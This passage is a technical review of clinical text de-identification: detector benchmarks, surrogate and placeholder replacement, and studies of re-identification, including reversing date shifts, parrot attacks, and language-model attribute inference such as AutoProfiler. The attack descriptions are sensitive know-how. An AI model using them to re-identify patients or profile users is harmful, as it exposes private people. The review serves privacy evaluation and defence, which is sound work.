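Different detectors miss different identifiers, so it makes sense to combine them. *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (Burkin, 2026) describes DeidSharp, a free toolkit that runs rules, a clinical tagger and a local language model on the same note and removes everything that any of them flags. If one detector crashes, the program returns nothing, so that nobody mistakes a partly cleaned note for a finished one. The language model, Google's Gemma 4, runs on a single graphics card and uses some of the computer's main memory. It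 takes 0.4 seconds to process a short nursing note and 7.5 seconds to process a discharge summary.

During development, the language model alone found 95.6% of identifiers and the tagger alone 87.0%. Together they found 98.7%, mostly because the tagger caught place names the language model missed, but precision dropped from 88% to 57%. Burkin tried to recover some precision by having the language model review the flagged words. The model could usefully reject the tagger's false alarms, as long as place names were excluded from the review. When it also reviewed its own findings, it rejected about a quarter of the true identifiers.

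Burkin then compared the toolkit with other open tools on two sets of hospital notes that contained realistic false identifiers:

| Detector | Nursing notes: recall | Nursing notes: precision | Discharge summaries: recall | Discharge summaries: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeidSharp, all three layers | 98.9% | 54.3% | 95.3% | 95.9% |
| DeidSharp without the tagger | 96.5% | 83.2% | 94.0% | 99.3% |
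| deid (rules and lists) | 97.3% | 72.6% | 92.1% | 95.8% |
| Philter (rules and lists) | 91.5% | 6.7% | 99.4% | 72.5% |
| Stanford/Penn tagger | 96.1% | 63.6% | 73.8% | 98.3% |
| OpenAI Privacy Filter | 32.9% | 59.2% | 28.8% | 96.4% |

The older rule-based tools did surprisingly well. deid's programmers built it on these same nursing notes, and DeidSharp's lead over it there was small enough to be due to chance. The Stanford/Penn tagger's low recall on discharge summaries came almost entirely from names that Burkin put into blanks of unclear type, so it may not reflect how the tagger performs on real notes. Burkin was also testing his own tool, although he chose the main comparisons before the final run.

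The last row shows an OpenAI model for removing personal data from text, which people can run on their own machines. OpenAI released it in April 2026 (Bloomberg Tax, *OpenAI Releases Privacy Filter Model to Redact Personal Data*, 2026). The company converted a text-generating model into a tagger with eight categories, including private persons, private dates and account numbers. OpenAI reports an F1 of 96% on a public benchmark, but vendors have an interest in good results, and outside tests on medical text have been much less favorable.

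Hellemans and colleagues measured 72.1% recall for the model on Dutch hospital notes. In general-practice notes, it removed 11% of the harmless text. *OpenAI Privacy Filter* (Uppala, 2026) reports 82% recall but only 32% precision on invented medical text.

Part of the gap may arise because Burkin scored the filter against the identifiers that Safe Harbor lists, whereas OpenAI designed it to leave public information in place and none of its eight categories covers hospital names. OpenAI warns that the filter is "not an anonymization tool" and advises human review and further training for medical use. In one of OpenAI's tests, a small amount of extra training raised F1 from 54% to 96%.

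### Why the scores don't form a ranking

The same output can score differently under different counting rules. Suppose a scrubber turns "14 March 1971" into "14 March [DATE]". Burkin's main measure would count the date as found, because the scrubber touched part of it. A word-by-word count would credit the scrubber with one word out of three. Posada and colleagues would call it a miss, because they require a detector to cover at least 80% of an identifier's characters. The choice of rule can also change how tools rank. Philter touched 99.4% of identifiers in the discharge summaries but covered only 83% of their characters, a smaller share than deid covered.

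Averages can also hide the identifiers that matter most. Dates made up 72% of the identifiers in the Texas notes, so a tool that handles dates well gets a good overall score almost regardless of how well it handles names. Of the 6,901 words from names in the Oxford records, only 31 belonged to patients or relatives, and the rest belonged to staff. A system could therefore miss every patient's name and still score over 99% on names.

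Accuracy, the share of all words labeled correctly, makes a scrubber look better than it is, just as specificity does. *Not What the Doctor Ordered* (Aghakasiri, Zambare and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research on large models, lists one study in which GPT-4 had 99% accuracy but only 83% recall. It also reports that researchers used different datasets, or different parts of the same one, and sometimes didn't publish their prompts. Two papers tested GPT-4 without examples on versions of the same benchmark. One reported an F1 of 0.58 and the other 0.99.

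### When the answer key is wrong

All these scores are reliable only if the people who marked up the notes caught every identifier. Palacios and colleagues found that their annotators had missed some. In 414 cases, the language models removed words that the answer key listed as harmless. An expert reviewed 49 of these cases, and all 49 were real identifiers, such as hospital abbreviations, building names and codes for operating rooms.

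The team then corrected the key for the ten notes with the most disagreements, adding 227 identifiers to the original 1,531. Sonnet's recall on those notes with the basic prompt fell from 97.2% to 84.7%. It had found about 1,489 identifiers by either key, so the basic prompt had caught practically none of the 227 the human annotators had missed. The prompt that named local categories reached 98.0% on the corrected key.

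When the key omits an identifier, a detector that catches it is charged with a false alarm, and one that misses it is not penalized. The drop of 12.5 points is a worst case, since the researchers chose the ten notes where the problem was greatest. The models in Bordeaux also found nine identifiers that both experts had missed. OpenAI says that correcting the labels in its benchmark raised Privacy Filter's F1 from 96% to 97.4%. Nearly all of the gain came from higher precision, as one would expect if the key had been missing real identifiers, but OpenAI was correcting the labels used to score its own model.

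Some of these disputes are about what the rules require. Palacios and colleagues argue that a hospital's name can fall under Safe Harbor's catch-all item for unique characteristics, but Rorris, Stanitsa and colleagues (2026), in *Morpheus*, write that Safe Harbor doesn't require hospitals to remove their own names. Either way, the hospital's name helps an attacker, as it helped Sweeney in Washington State.

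### From recall to exposure

Recall measures the share of identifiers a scrubber finds, but a hospital releases whole notes. If a scrubber finds each identifier with probability r, and its misses are independent, it finds all k identifiers in a note with probability r^k. With 98% recall, it would fully clean about 67% of notes that contain 20 identifiers (0.98^20). That share rises to 82% with 99% recall and 98% with 99.9% recall. Cleaning 99% of these notes would require a recall of about 99.95%.

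The scrubber is less likely to catch every identifier when a patient has many notes. Ten notes like these contain 200 identifiers, and the chance that the scrubber catches them all is 2% at 98% recall, 13% at 99% and 82% at 99.9%.

Rorris and colleagues built a scrubber for Greek medical text and tested it on 500 invented discharge notes with an average of 16 identifiers each. It removed 96.6% of the identifiers. At that rate, the formula predicts that 58% of the notes would have no identifiers left, which matches the observed share.

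The match is partly luck, because the misses were far from random. Of the 271 identifiers that survived, 197 were hospital names or addresses in letterheads. For instance, the scrubber failed to recognize a short brand name when it appeared alone in a letterhead. Such an error recurs across a hospital's notes, with one or two misses in each, so it looks much like random scatter if one only counts notes.

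Real misses cluster because they have shared causes. A detector that misses a hospital's abbreviation once will probably miss it every time. It may also miss a patient's unusual name in note after note, while other patients are not exposed at all. Sometimes a single error affects a whole note. Mistral 7B failed to clean 63 of the Bordeaux notes, and for 29 of those it had returned "ANONYMOUS" even though the note contained identifiers. When misses are concentrated in a few notes, more notes are clean than the formula predicts, but the others expose more identifiers.

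For the same reason, a second check catches fewer of the remaining identifiers than it would if its errors were independent of the first's. Two independent detectors, each with 98% recall, would together miss only 0.04% of identifiers. In Burkin's development tests, 1.3% of identifiers got past both the tagger and the language model, compared with about 0.6% if their errors had been independent. Rorris and colleagues scanned the cleaned notes with a separate program that looked for recognizable formats such as phone numbers. It flagged two of the 271 remaining identifiers, but only seven of the 271 were of a type it was meant to catch. Among the four best models in the Texas test, about 20% of misses were shared.

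How much a miss matters depends on what it reveals, and a hospital can't tell from overall recall alone whether the missed text is letterheads or details that identify patients. None of the Greek notes still contained the patient's own full name, birth date, phone number or identity number, although three contained a relative's phone number or a companion's surname. In Bordeaux, names remained in four of the 3,000 notes, and only one was a patient's.

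### Uneven protection across names and languages

De-identification tools miss some groups' names more often than others. *Behind the Mask* (2022) tested tools from Amazon, Google and Microsoft on names from several sources. In one set, Google's tool missed 51% of the names of Asian and Pacific Islander people and 19% of white people's names. Microsoft's missed 29% and 26%. The pattern varied, and in another set Google's tool missed fewer Hispanic names than white ones. A larger analysis of clinical records, *In the Name of Fairness* (2023), also found systematic differences between demographic groups.

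Newer detectors still have the problem. Zambare and colleagues tested models trained on US-style identifiers by replacing the names, addresses and phone numbers in English notes with ones typical of other languages. BERT's recall fell from 99% to between 75% (Bengali) and 83%, depending on the language. Llama-70B's stayed at 95% or above, though it still removed too much harmless text. Differences in results between men's and women's names were mostly small.

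The format of a name can affect recall as much as the name itself. When Hellemans and colleagues replaced the names in their notes with others, recall barely changed, but writing patients' names in a different format lowered the hospital-trained model's recall by up to 19 points.

Text in other languages is even harder. Uppala tested how well Privacy Filter finds people's names in general text. The F1 score averaged 0.21 for languages in the Latin alphabet, and was 0.04 for Persian and 0.03 for Ukrainian. The score for Hindi was 0.27, above the Latin average, so an unfamiliar script can't be the whole explanation. Uppala suspects gaps in the training data.

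More varied training data helped in Zambare and colleagues' experiment. They retrained BERT and two related taggers on notes with identifiers from several languages and regions, leaving out the language or region they would test. Recall on the omitted language or region was at least 95% in every case and usually above 98%. The identifiers came from a program with few names for some languages, so real patients' names may be harder to detect.

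## What to put in place of an identifier

Once a detector has marked an identifier, the hospital has to delete it or replace it. That choice affects how useful the note remains and how easily a reader can spot the identifiers the detector missed. Realistic false values preserve more of the note than blanks or labels do, and they can hide some missed names, but they can't make up for a detector that misses many.

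### One note in several forms

Suppose the harbor pilot's name is Ellen Marsh, and her note contains these two sentences: "Ms. Marsh, a harbor pilot, came in on 3 May 2025 after a crane accident. Dr. Okafor will see Ms. Marsh on 17 May 2025."

| Method | The note afterwards |
|---|---|
| Deletion | Ms. , a harbor pilot, came in on after a crane accident. Dr. will see Ms. on . |
| Placeholders | Ms. [PATIENT], a harbor pilot, came in on [DATE] after a crane accident. Dr. [DOCTOR] will see Ms. [PATIENT] on [DATE]. |
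| Generalization | The patient, a maritime worker, came in during 2025 after a workplace injury. A doctor will see her in 2025. |
| Surrogates, with dates shifted by 10 days | Ms. Tilley, a harbor pilot, came in on 13 May 2025 after a crane accident. Dr. Brandt will see Ms. Tilley on 27 May 2025. |

If dates are deleted or replaced with placeholders, a researcher can no longer tell that a patient's second visit came two weeks after the first. Unlike deletion, placeholders show what kind of detail was removed, but they give every doctor the same label, so a reader cannot tell two doctors in the same note apart.

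Generalization keeps a true but vaguer value, such as only the year of a date. This can lose the order and spacing of events. The *Report of the Medical Image De-Identification (MIDI) Task Group* (2023) points out that researchers may need to know the time between two scans, or between a scan and the injection of a contrast agent.

Surrogates and date shifting keep the note readable and preserve the 14-day gap, but they leave the crane accident and the rare job in place. *A Markov Chain Replacement Strategy for Surrogate Identifiers* (Osborne, Trotter and colleagues, 2025) describes BRATsynthetic, a free program that makes surrogates for 27 categories of identifier. None of these categories covers the details of an unusual accident, so someone has to remove those by hand. Other methods rewrite whole passages. Some keep rewriting until an attacking model can no longer guess personal details,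 and others add random noise to the choice of words.

### Keeping one patient's story together

A patient usually has many notes. If a program draws a new surrogate for the same name in each note, Dr. Okafor may become Dr. Brandt in May and Dr. Lund in June, and a researcher will think the patient changed doctors. *Consistent Relexicalization of Clinical Documents using Graph-Based Approach* (Das, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) calls this identity fragmentation. The opposite error, identity merging, gives two people the same surrogate.

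One solution is to compute each surrogate from the real value and a secret key. *TIDE 2.0* (Posada, Datta and Desai, 2026) describes a free tool that does this. Under one key, "Okafor" always produces the same false name, so the hospital doesn't need to store a table of real and false names that someone could steal. Under a new key, everyone gets new surrogates, so an attacker can't use them to link two releases, although identical clinical text could still reveal the match. The tool picks names from a limited list, so it sometimes gives different people the same false name. In a test with invented names, this affected 0.4% of 2,000 names and 3.3% of 20,000.

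The program also has to recognize different forms of the same name. Das and colleagues show a note in which an older method turned "Jon Smith" and "J Smith", who were the same doctor, into "Morgan Blake" and "B Cooper". Their own system, G-RELIC, keeps a graph of the people in a patient's documents. For each new mention, it first looks for an exact match on something like a record number. If it finds none, it picks out people with similar names and the same gender and gives each a score:

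score = Σ wᵢSᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Here Sᵢ is how closely the two people match on detail i, such as city or age, and wᵢ is the weight of that detail. The sums include only details known for both. If the best score exceeds a threshold and the match passes a consistency check, the program treats the two as one person. If the match fails the check, the program logs it for someone to review. If no score exceeds the threshold, the program adds a new person to the graph.

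G-RELIC also moves all of a patient's dates by one offset and then checks that the result makes sense. In a record of a 2023 visit, the older method changed the patient's birth year from 1973 to 1980 but left in a reference to his 50th birthday.

In a test on 400 documents from 50 patients, G-RELIC replaced 92.5% of mentions consistently, compared with 62.1% for a method using rules and prompts. For consistent dates and times, the scores were 91.9% and 46.0%. These are large gains, but the developers, at Oracle Health, were testing their own system, and only half the documents were authentic records from outside clinics. The name score measures consistency within a document, so it doesn't directly show whether Dr. Okafor keeps the same surrogate from one document to the next. About 18% of the checks on the order of events failed. Shifting two dates by the same offset can't reverse their order,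 so the system had probably missed or misread some dates.

Date shifting can be undone if an attacker learns one true date. If he finds the date of the pilot's accident in a newspaper, he can work out her offset and restore every other date in her record. Even without a newspaper, he may be able to narrow the offset down. Hellemans and colleagues found that staff had written 91.4% of their hospital's notes from Monday to Friday. In a long record, the two quiet days of each week would show where the weekends had been, which would rule out about six of every seven possible offsets. Posada and colleagues shifted the dates in their public SHIELD notes by 3 to 90 days. If an attacker knew the direction of the shift, the weekend pattern would reduce the 88 possible offsets to 12 or 13.

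Hellemans and colleagues recommend offsets of more than a year where possible. But a large offset can cause trouble if the reader has access to today's date, as a chatbot does. In an example from *Veil-Then-Reveal* (2026), an offset of about nine years moved a pending follow-up appointment in a clinical document into the past. Keeping the appointment in the future limited the offset to 27 days, unless the program also changed the date the document gave as the present.

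### Clinical facts lost along the way

Scrubbing can also remove medical content that identified nobody. Aghakasiri and colleagues took 500 words that each tool had wrongly changed, and a computer scientist and a physician judged whether each change affected clinical information. Removing "stop" from "stop smoking" affected it, as did removing a drug's dose. Physicians rated a change as high severity if it could affect diagnosis or treatment.

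The last column below scales the samples up to each tool's full number of wrong changes. It is a rough estimate, especially where the reviewers found few relevant changes.

| Text and tool | Clinically relevant, of 500 | High severity | Estimated relevant changes per document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referral letters: Llama-3.3 | 89 | 67 | 2 |
| Referral letters: ClinicalBERT + Presidio | 14 | 10 | 4 |
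| Referral letters: Deidentify (modified) | 22 | 15 | 4 |
| Discharge summaries: Llama-3.3 | 252 | 195 | 13 |
| Discharge summaries: ClinicalBERT | 263 | 218 | 4 |
| Discharge summaries: Deidentify | 444 | 387 | 14 |

On the referral letters, Llama's mistakes were the most likely to matter, but it made so few that it probably did the least damage overall. On the discharge summaries, it did about three times as much damage as ClinicalBERT. That comparison may make ClinicalBERT look better than it is, because its developers had trained it on text from the same database. Llama also rewrote each note in full, which may have caused some of its changes.

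Physicians can't review every release, so researchers want an automatic measure of this loss. An earlier measure uses a model to predict diagnosis codes from the note before and after scrubbing, then compares the two sets. Its results hardly matched the human judgments, with a correlation of −0.34 on the referral letters and 0.04 on the discharge summaries, probably because a missing dose or family history rarely changes a diagnosis code.

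Aghakasiri and colleagues propose a replacement called CIRE. It lines up the original and scrubbed notes, cuts them into pieces of 20 words, and uses Llama to judge whether each piece has lost or changed any clinical meaning. The score is the share of pieces whose clinical meaning is intact. It correlated much better with human judgment on the letters (0.78) but only moderately on the summaries (0.40), and each figure comes from just 10 documents. On summaries that Llama had scrubbed, 64 of CIRE's 72 alarms in a development test were false. CIRE's prompt treats dates other than the year of birth as clinically irrelevant, so it would not detect the loss of the two-week gap between the pilot's visits.

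Accuracy at classifying diagnoses can also stay steady when badly chosen surrogates have damaged other information in the records. In *Surrogate Substitution Preserves PHI Detectability*, Bao, Feng and colleagues (2026) asked language models to classify diagnoses in Spanish case reports. Replacing the identifiers with surrogates or asterisks changed accuracy by no more than one point. But accuracy at identifying the patient's age group fell by 5 to 7 points with asterisks and by 14 to 23 points with a free tool that draws ages at random, so false ages misled the models more than missing ones. With a commercial tool from Custodian Labs, where the researchers work, the loss was at most 2.4 points.

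### Hiding missed names among false ones

If a detector misses the name "Marsh", it stands out in a note full of placeholders, but in a note full of surrogates a reader may take it for another false name. Carrell, Malin and colleagues (2013) proposed this defense in *Hiding in plain sight* and tested it on 81 notes with three readers. The surrogates concealed about 90% of the identifiers the software had missed. At that rate, a detector with 95% recall would leave only about 0.5% of identifiers recognizable.

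A larger test in 2020 was less encouraging. Four readers searched 200 notes from two health care organizations for real identifiers that the software had missed and left among the surrogates. On average they found 27% of them, so the surrogates hid about 73%. They found 23% of the missed patient names and 45% of the missed organization names. Readers from the institution that had written the notes did better than outsiders (32% against 22%). But only 37% of the details that readers picked out as real were real, so they often couldn't tell when they were right.

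A machine can do better by learning to miss the same identifiers as the hospital's detector. In a 2019 experiment known as a parrot attack, the attacker marked everything that looked like an identifier in half of an 800-note release and trained a tagger on it. Most of those identifiers were surrogates, which had replaced the real identifiers that the hospital's detector found. The new tagger therefore learned to mark the kinds of identifiers that the detector caught and miss the rest. The attacker then searched the other half of the notes for identifiers that the tagger had not marked. This exposed 211 of 310 identifiers that the hospital's detector had missed, or 68%, but the attacker also mistook 191 surrogates for real identifiers, which gave a precision of about 52%.

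Using the same surrogate for every mention of a name makes a missed name easier for an attacker to spot. If the pilot's real name, Marsh, occurs seven times and the detector misses one, the released note has six Tilleys and one Marsh. Osborne and colleagues suggest varying the surrogates. Their program keeps the previous surrogate at each mention with a probability of one half and otherwise draws a new one. The note might then contain three Tilleys, two Bakers, one Novak and one Marsh, so the real name no longer stands out.

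In their simulations, a detector that missed 0.1% of critical identifiers left at least one exposed in 27.1% of documents with consistent surrogates and in 0.1% with the new method. These figures depend on how they define exposure. With consistent surrogates, they count every missed name as exposed, although the human readers in 2020 overlooked most of the missed patient names. With the new method, they count a missed name as exposed only if it appears more often than the most repeated surrogate. They ran no tests with attackers. The new method also makes one patient's story harder to follow, since a reader of the note above couldn't tell how many patients it describes.

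### Surrogates and placeholders under attack

In *The Text Beside the Image*, Maier, Hinrichs-Mayer and colleagues (2026) compared surrogates and placeholders directly. They ran 15 detectors on four collections of text: 400 German discharge letters, 1,268 court judgments, 5,994 news articles and other documents, and 58,636 emails from the failed energy company Enron. They then prepared an unmodified version of each collection, one with consistent surrogates, and one with placeholders. Both edited versions replaced exactly the same passages, so any difference between them came from the replacements.

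To protect identities, they recommend removing everything that any of 13 detectors flags. They left out two other detectors because those were far slower and didn't improve detection. Sensitivity here is the share of words in people's names that the detectors found.

| Text | Sensitivity for people | Specificity | Chance that a person is still named in a given document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge letters | 99.98% | 86.9% | 0.05% |
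| Court judgments | 99.6% | 85.0% | 0.83% |
| News and other genres | 93.5% | 93.2% | 5.43% |
| Enron emails | 99.1% | 62.4% | 1.60% |

The detectors missed one of 2,800 mentions of people in the discharge letters. They also removed about 13% of the harmless words in the letters and 38% in the emails. Some kind of identifier, not necessarily a name, remained in 9.5% of the letters. In the news collection, which includes three languages, sensitivity for people was 99.1% in English but 87.8% in Arabic.

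One attack matched the most frequent surrogates with the most common real names, but this identified nobody. The only names it got right were ones that the detectors had missed.

A second attack used the words around the surrogates, not the surrogates themselves. On the emails, it built a profile of the words that appeared near mentions of each of 3,697 people, then tried to match mentions in other emails to the right person. With unmodified text, it ranked the correct person first 71.98% of the time. After replacement, that fell to 0.93%, or 3.94% for an attacker who had trained on labeled examples of other people. Random guessing would succeed 0.03% of the time, so some identifying information survived.

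This attack worked better when the detectors missed more names. Removing only what at least two detectors had flagged lowered sensitivity for people from 99.1% to 83.1%, left 1,816 real names in the emails instead of 152, and raised the untrained attacker's success from 0.93% to 5.09%. Removing only what all the detectors had flagged lowered sensitivity to 4.4% and raised the attacker's success to 25.51%. Maier (2026), in an essay also called *The Text Beside the Image*, concludes that organizations should "spend on recall, not on cleverer replacement".

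Achieving that recall makes the text less useful. The researchers ran a program that tags names and other entities on both the original and the de-identified text, then measured how well the results agreed. On the court judgments, agreement was 0.478 when they removed everything that any of the 15 detectors had flagged, and 0.898 when they removed only what a majority had flagged. The form of replacement also mattered, but neither surrogates nor placeholders were always better. A program that sorts passages into sections of a discharge letter scored 0.749 on the original letters, 0.072 less with surrogates and 0.038 less with placeholders. For finding medications, surrogates lowered the score by about 0.02 under the strictest removal rule and had no clear effect under the majority rule. However, the program that finds medications scored only 0.371 on the original letters, so its scores are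 a poor measure of how much information survived.

Entity agreement on the discharge letters was 0.611 with surrogates and 0.004 with placeholders. Maier explains that the gap is mostly an artifact, because the program never recognizes "[PERSON]" as a name and so counts every placeholder as a disagreement.

The clinical evidence is weaker than suggested by Maier's further claim that pseudonymizing clinical text has become very safe. The discharge letters were already de-identified, so the researchers had inserted false names for the detectors to find. Over half the patients appeared in only one letter, so the attacker had nothing from which to build their profiles. The word-profile attack succeeded only 2.73% of the time on the letters even before the names were replaced, so its near-zero success rate afterwards is little evidence that the replacements protect patients. The researchers also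 left all dates in the text and did not measure what an attacker could do with them.

The last attack tested whether a language model could recognize the person behind a replaced name. The researchers gave OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B one marked mention and a list of ten candidates, so guessing would be right 10% of the time. On the court judgments, the model chose correctly 99.5% of the time with the original text, 34.0% with placeholders and 11.0% with surrogates. On the news collection, it scored 63.0% with placeholders and 29.0% with surrogates. On the discharge letters, which are not public, it scored close to chance with both placeholders and surrogates.

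This is probably because the model had seen many of the public documents in training and could still recall whom a text was about when a placeholder hid the name, whereas a surrogate steered it towards a different name. *SurrogateShield* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a smaller trial, in which Anthropic's Claude was asked to recover the original details from 100 disguised messages. Claude recovered none of the values behind surrogates and 1.53% of those behind placeholders.

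This advantage depends on the attacker believing the surrogates are real. Telling gpt-oss-120B how the scheme worked raised its score on the court judgments from 11.0% to 16.5%. An attacker could also recover the placeholder version by replacing every surrogate with "[PERSON]". When the researchers did this to the court judgments and news documents, the result matched the placeholder version exactly every time, though an outsider would first have to find the surrogates. The model also had a shortlist of ten people that included the right one. A real attacker might have no shortlist, but he could use a search agent to look for the case online, which none of these tests allowed.

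## How models infer what was removed

A language model can't have memorized the harbor pilot's hospital note in training, because the note was never public, but it may still infer much of what the hospital removed. Researchers call this attribute inference. It works because illnesses, jobs, habits and turns of phrase vary with age, place and income. In tests, models have usually guessed sex and location well, and age and income less well. The largest test on hospital notes suggests that such guesses alone seldom identify the right patient.

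### Clues in the pilot's note

Suppose the hospital goes further than Safe Harbor and also removes the pilot's year of birth, her ZIP area and every "she" and "her". One sentence of the note now reads: "Patient, a harbor pilot with Fabry disease, reports hot flashes for the past year and has felt 'wicked tired' since a crane accident."

| Remaining detail | Likely inference | Reason |
|---|---|---|
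| Hot flashes | A woman of about 45 to 55 | They are a common symptom of menopause |
| "Wicked tired" | New England | The phrase is regional slang |
| Harbor pilot | Lives near a large port, has a good income | The job is local and well paid |

Together, these details point to a well-paid woman of about 50 who lives near a New England port, probably Boston. None of this is certain. Hot flashes have other causes, and Portland and Providence have harbor pilots too. Deleting "1971" and "021" removed the direct statements of her age and home area but left other evidence of both.

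*On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) gives a similar example from a public dataset. The writer complains about traffic at the Industrial Area roundabout and a mall that was crowded before Maghrib, the Muslim sunset prayer. The writer also remembers coming home from school in 2010 and watching the opening ceremony of the Asian Games. The paper infers that the writer lives in Doha and is about 28 to 33. Doha fits the clues, but the age range is too narrow, because someone at school in 2010 could be about 22 to 34 in 2026.

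### Reddit comments

Much of the current research builds on a test in *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) that asked language models to infer eight attributes, including location, age, sex and income, from the comments of 520 Reddit users. The attack needs no training. A program puts a user's comments into a fixed prompt, and the model returns its three best guesses for each attribute. In one example, a user complains about waiting at an intersection for a "hook turn", and GPT-4 infers that the user is from Melbourne, where drivers use that maneuver.

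GPT-4's first guess was correct for 85.5% of 1,066 attributes, and one of its three guesses was correct for 95.2%. Its first guess was right for 97.8% of sexes, 86.2% of locations, 78.3% of ages and 62.5% of incomes. The researchers estimated that the models cost a hundredth as much as human readers and worked 240 times as fast.

GPT-4's answer counted as correct if it matched the label the researchers had given the user after reading the same comments. The researchers could also see which Reddit forum each comment came from, and they searched the web in hard cases. No user confirmed the labels. The researchers chose forums where people were likely to reveal personal details, and left out labels they were unsure of. The 85.5% therefore applies to attributes that a careful human could infer, and an average user's comments would probably reveal fewer of those.

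The researchers then ran a commercial tool from Microsoft over the comments to mask places, names, organizations, dates, ages and other details. GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from about 86% to about 55%. Across the attributes that the tool was supposed to protect, the effect depended on how hard the researchers had found each one to infer:

| Difficulty for human readers | Accuracy on original text | Accuracy on masked text |
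|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 85.0% | 43.9% |
| 2 | 78.2% | 59.2% |
| 3 | 77.9% | 64.2% |
| 4 | 84.2% | 52.6% |
| 5 (hardest) | 69.2% | 61.5% |

Masking helped most where a user had more or less stated the attribute. It helped less at levels 2 and 3, where the evidence was more like the hook turn. Level 4 does not fit this pattern, probably because the clues there were often names of local things, such as an event, which the tool could mask. The small drop at level 5 means little because it is a difference of one correct answer, from nine to eight out of 13.

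These results also mix inference with missed identifiers. If the tool overlooked the name of a suburb, GPT-4 could read it, and the study doesn't separate such cases from real inferences.

### Four agents or one prompt

A user with thousands of posts may reveal an attribute only through small clues scattered among them. *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes AutoProfiler, which divides the work among four agents, each a language model with its own instructions. The Strategist decides what to do next, and the Retriever fetches posts in batches of 10. The Extractor lists personal details, each with a confidence score and supporting evidence. The Summarizer merges these details into the existing profile and resolves contradictions. The cycle repeats until no posts remain.

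On Reddit, AutoProfiler inferred an average of 86 details per user. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 1,000 details and judged every one with a confidence score of 4 or 5 to be correct, but they had no independent record of the users' lives. They had better evidence for a group of academics on Twitter, because they could check the inferred details against personal and professional web pages. A Microsoft tool had first masked names, places, organizations, events and numbers in the tweets. AutoProfiler still got 88% to 90% of the details right with GPT-4 and 90% to 91% with GPT-5. However, academics tend to tweet about their work, so their jobs and education are easy to guess.

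Du and colleagues also compared AutoProfiler with the single prompt from Staab and colleagues on SynthPAI, a public set of comments by invented Reddit users. With GPT-4, AutoProfiler was better on all eight attributes. It got 95.4% of occupations right, compared with 73.9% for the single prompt, and 80.6% of ages, compared with 69.4%.

*GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) later compared the two methods and did not find this advantage. On SynthPAI with GPT-4o, the single prompt scored 88.7% and AutoProfiler 88.3%. The paper also compared them on real Reddit histories, with ages and sexes taken from tags that users display beside their names. Among the 143 users for whom every method gave a usable answer, the single prompt was right 94.8% of the time and AutoProfiler 82.2%. AutoProfiler also failed to finish for 64 of the 208 users, mostly those with long histories.

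A more capable model may need less help from a team of agents, but that can't be the whole explanation, because Du and colleagues still found an advantage for the team with GPT-5. Scoring may also matter, since Khan and colleagues accepted vaguer answers, such as an age range that included the true age. Their own system scored below the single prompt in both tests, and they had no obvious reason to favor the simpler method, so an attacker probably doesn't need an elaborate system.

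Their system, GraphProfiler, was built to trace each guess to the posts behind it. On the real histories, it typically cited about 3% of a user's posts. GPT-4o guessed correctly 51.9% of the time from those posts alone, compared with 7.5% from the same number of random posts. A few posts therefore contain much of the evidence, and a user could hide a good deal by editing them. But the full system was right 84.6% of the time, so the other posts also contain useful clues.

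### Chat logs and users' own answers

A stricter test compares a model's guesses with what people report about themselves. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) uses the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan who donated them and filled in a survey. The researchers removed messages in which users described themselves, such as "As a single mother...", and asked Llama-3.3-70B to infer each user's country, gender and age group.

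The average F1, weighted by the size of each group, was 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age. Most of the evidence for country and gender was in the first 5% of a user's history.

The result for country may overstate how much the model inferred. The paper's introduction describes removing named entities, which would include places, but according to its methods section, the researchers used that step only to count disclosures. The filter they used to remove messages looked for statements about age, gender, family role, religion and ethnicity. A message asking about rents in Lagos could therefore have stayed, although an ordinary scrubber would have masked the city. Some Brazilians presumably also wrote in Portuguese, which would usually reveal their country.

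The errors often reflected stereotypes. The researchers read 600 of the model's explanations and found that it tended to associate technical topics with men, technical skill with Western countries, fluent English with Americans, and modern interests with young people. It misidentified half of the women as men and placed about half of the Pakistani users in the wrong country, often the United States or Britain. It didn't correctly identify any user aged 45 or over. People who fit the model's stereotypes are therefore easier to profile, while others may get false profiles. Without the mention of hot flashes, a model like this might well assume the harbor pilot was a man.

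Some conversations reveal far more than these averages suggest. In the most extreme case reported in *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026), a model correctly inferred 15 of 21 attributes from one conversation. There is less evidence about interviews. *SPARC* (2026) points out that the main collections for testing attribute inference consist of social media text, not transcribed speech.

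### Exam questions with the sexes swapped

Medical text contains its own clues to what was removed. In *Residual Attribute Leakage Is an Interface*, Duong, Shin and colleagues (2026) de-identified 1,249 patient descriptions from medical exam questions and asked GPT-4o-mini for each patient's sex. They scored the answers by AUC, the chance that the model assigns a randomly chosen man a higher probability of being male than a randomly chosen woman. Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect model scores 1.

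Ordinary de-identification leaves in pronouns and words such as "husband", and the AUC for inferring a patient's sex from the de-identified text was 0.888. When the researchers also masked every word on a list of such terms, the AUC fell only to 0.737. The remaining evidence probably came largely from the medical content, since many conditions are more common in one sex.

The researchers then tried replacing words that revealed a patient's sex with their opposites, such as "he" for "she". The AUC fell to 0.18, so the model usually had the sexes the wrong way round. This version of the text was the safest by some common measures of privacy, because the model rarely gave the right answer, but anyone who knows the answers are reversed can flip them. When the researchers told the model about the swap, the average probability it gave to the true sex rose from 0.252 to 0.769. False values can mislead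 an attacker without removing the information, especially if they follow a fixed rule.

Test results also depend on which model acts as the attacker. Switching between models changed the outcome in 124 of 504 comparisons between de-identified texts. In 119 of these, a difference was statistically clear with one model but not with another, and in the other five the ranking reversed.

### Two paths back to the patient

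Jiang and colleagues estimated how often inferred attributes would identify the right patient. They used 222,949 notes on 170,283 patients from NYU Langone, a large New York hospital system, and de-identified the notes with Philter, one of the rule-based tools that Burkin tested.

They draw their argument about correlated details as a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. Arrows run from the patient's identity, meaning the circumstances of her life, to sensitive details, medical facts and other details such as hobbies, and from all three to the note. Scrubbing cuts the arrow from the sensitive details to the note but leaves two indirect paths:

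- scrubbed note ← medical facts ← identity → sensitive details
- scrubbed note ← other details ← identity → sensitive details

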